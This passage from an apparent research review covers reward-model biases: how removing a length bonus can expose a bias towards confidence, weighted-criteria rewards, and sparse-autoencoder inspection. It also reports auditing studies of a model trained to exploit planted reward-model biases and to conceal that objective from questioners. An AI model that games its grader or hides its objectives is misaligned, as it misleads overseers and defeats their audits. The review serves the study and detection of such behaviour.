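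The researchers conclude that the penalty redirected the pressure from length to confidence. To see how this could happen, suppose a grader adds 2 points per 100 words and takes off 0.3 points for sounding unsure. A 20-word hedge gains 0.4 points for its length and loses 0.3 for its tone, for a net gain of 0.1. If the developer removes the length bonus, which had been hiding the effect of the bias towards confidence, the same hedge loses 0.3 points and training will now remove it.

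The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not test directly whether training had made the model rely more on sounding confident to earn rewards, so the penalty may have damaged its trivia answers in some other way. The 41% accuracy also has a wide 95% interval (29% to 52%), and the experiment used only one model, one grader and one set of training prompts.

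*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of failure, even if every answer has a gold label. The labels describe the answers in the test set, but training produces different ones. The proof changes only the model that trains against the grader and keeps the grader, the repair and the test set the same. The repair works with one starting model, but with others quality falls or another bias grows. In the hedging example, removing the length bonus would not affect the confidence of a model that never hedged.

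Fixed tests can still be useful on average. The paper cites an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models worked for choosing the best of several answers, and 0.61 with how well they worked for reinforcement learning.

A second experiment found failures in an existing correction for length bias, which estimates how scores change with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, all four of the newer models now tended to favour shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. When the corrected models picked the best of several maths solutions, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The activation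 repair by Fein and colleagues did better, improving the chosen answers for four of the five models. Three members of that team also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*.

The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend testing a repaired grader with at least two starting models, and measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy after optimisation. Even these tests could not rule out that the repair had strengthened a bias towards some feature nobody measured.

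More sophisticated repairs also require the developer to name a feature first. Li and colleagues train a reward model to predict the preferred answer while limiting how much information its internal activations carry about a chosen attribute, such as length or format. This can remove complicated relationships that a simple correlation would miss. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with users' mistakes, which is exactly half a point in the example with a half-point bonus. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell when the user is wrong.

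### Reading a bias as a weight

A conventional reward model returns a score without showing what contributed to it. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, instead built a reward as a weighted sum of scores on named criteria. They derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models scored candidate answers on these criteria and also ranked the answers, using the constitution as guidance. For each model, the researchers then found the weights that best reproduced its rankings.

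The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS 20B and near zero for Qwen3 14B, but positive for Gemma 3 12B. This suggests that Gemma's rankings favoured sycophantic answers despite its instructions, which a developer could find by checking that one weight.

Gaebler and colleagues then replaced the fitted weight with a penalty, selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained the models on those answers. They asked the trained models to rate the same text twice, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings, even for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and maths solutions.

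The weight was easy to read because the researchers had already decided to measure sycophancy and worked out how. Agreement alone doesn't show sycophancy, since the model might have agreed anyway. The judge therefore compared each answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, which in effect builds a targeted edit into the criterion.

Reading the weights will not reveal every bias in the scores. If a judge gives long answers undeserved credit for accuracy, the length bias enters the reward through the weight on accuracy, and that weight looks reasonable. In this study, the same model scored the answers on each criterion and ranked them, so a preference for length could have affected both the scores and the rankings. Weights can also mislead when the criteria leave something out. If sycophantic answers are also warmer and no criterion measures warmth, the weight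 on sycophancy will partly reflect the appeal of warmth.

Leaving information out of a criterion can also help. One criterion measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so its weight cannot directly reward gender stereotypes. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour stereotyped job recommendations. Conventional reward models passed much of this bias on to the models trained with them, while rewards built from criteria passed on little.

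Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that the developer does not directly control behaviours missing from the criteria, and optimisation may push the model towards them. Their experiments selected the best answers from fixed sets, so they do not show what would happen if a model kept generating new answers to raise its reward, as in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

### Looking for features in the activations

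Researchers can also look for bias in an existing reward model's activations. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a bulleted list.

*SteerRM* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to reduce format bias in three steps:

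1. Create pairs of answers that differ in format or style.
2. Find the features that respond to the difference.
3. Suppress those features when the reward model scores new answers.

*BiasReducer* (2026) starts from the difference between a reward model's activations for a preferred answer and a rejected one. This difference mixes several attributes, because the preferred answer may be both longer and more confident. The paper explains that a sparse decomposition "alone does not determine which coordinate represents which response attribute", so the method trains particular features to track attributes chosen in advance. For length, it uses natural differences between answers, then lengthens and shortens answers to learn which direction means "longer".

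The meaning of a feature can be disputed even after it has been labelled. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model in which each feature has a readable weight. The paper gives the label "Guidance and support" to one feature with a positive weight, and lists it among those that match human preferences. But the passages that activate this feature include stock phrases such as "feel free to let me know", so another reader might reasonably call it a preference for polite filler.

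### Who decides which features are illegitimate?

Inspecting a grader can show that its score depends on length, but not whether it should. In the earlier example of two worlds, extra words are padding in one and useful detail in the other, but the grader's weights and activations are identical in both. Even a developer who understood them perfectly would need information about the task to know which world they were in.

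Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that comparing raters can sometimes replace this decision. Suppose one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and bold type. A method that keeps only the factors they share, accuracy and clarity, removes length and bold type without anyone having to identify them as biases.

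The proof assumes that every rater responds to all the legitimate factors and that no illegitimate factor influences every rater. If both raters liked long answers, the method would keep the preference for length. The lawyers who preferred longer legal work show how easily this could happen. Ng and colleagues focused their experiments on the easier case, in which the developer has already named the bias.

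### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover reward-model biases they had not been told about. Researchers had trained the audited model, which was not itself a grader, on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

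In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), four human teams investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all uncovered the objective. The fourth team could only send it prompts and did not find it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. It also exploited biases that the researchers had not trained it to exploit. After training in concealment, it almost never revealed its objective, even when another model questioned it over several turns.

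A sparse autoencoder was more informative. One of its features was active when the model exploited various biases, for example by recommending films or adding unnecessary decimal places. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked the different habits. However, Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the biases when they interpreted this feature. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, and the researchers were unsure whether it would have helped an audit team find the objective.

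Comparing a model before and after training can give more direct clues. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that a model has become more likely to use. For a model with these 52 biases, those words included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language named in another of the biases) and "AI". Someone would still have to work out what the words had in common.

AI auditors have had some success too. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent that had interpretability tools and could search the training data uncovered the original model's objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the tools and the search were key to success. These rates may be somewhat optimistic, because Anthropic had also used this audit while developing the agent.

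Internal access was less valuable in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with various hidden behaviours. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but an AI auditor did best with tools that only sent prompts to the model and read its answers. The difference may come partly from how researchers created the hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* found that models trained on invented documents, as Anthropic's was at first, were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

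These success rates do not measure how many unknown biases an audit would find in a real grader, because researchers can calculate them only when they know what they planted, and nobody has a complete list of a real grader's biases. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not represent those that arise naturally. Planted behaviours may also be easier to recognise as faults. Chocolate in an unsuitable recipe is clearly wrong, but a confident tone or a longer explanation could improve an answer.

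A developer could still use these tools to find candidate biases. Comparing a model before and after training against a real grader would produce a list of features that became more common, including some nobody had suspected. The developer could then use edited answers or gold labels to test whether the grader was right to reward each one.
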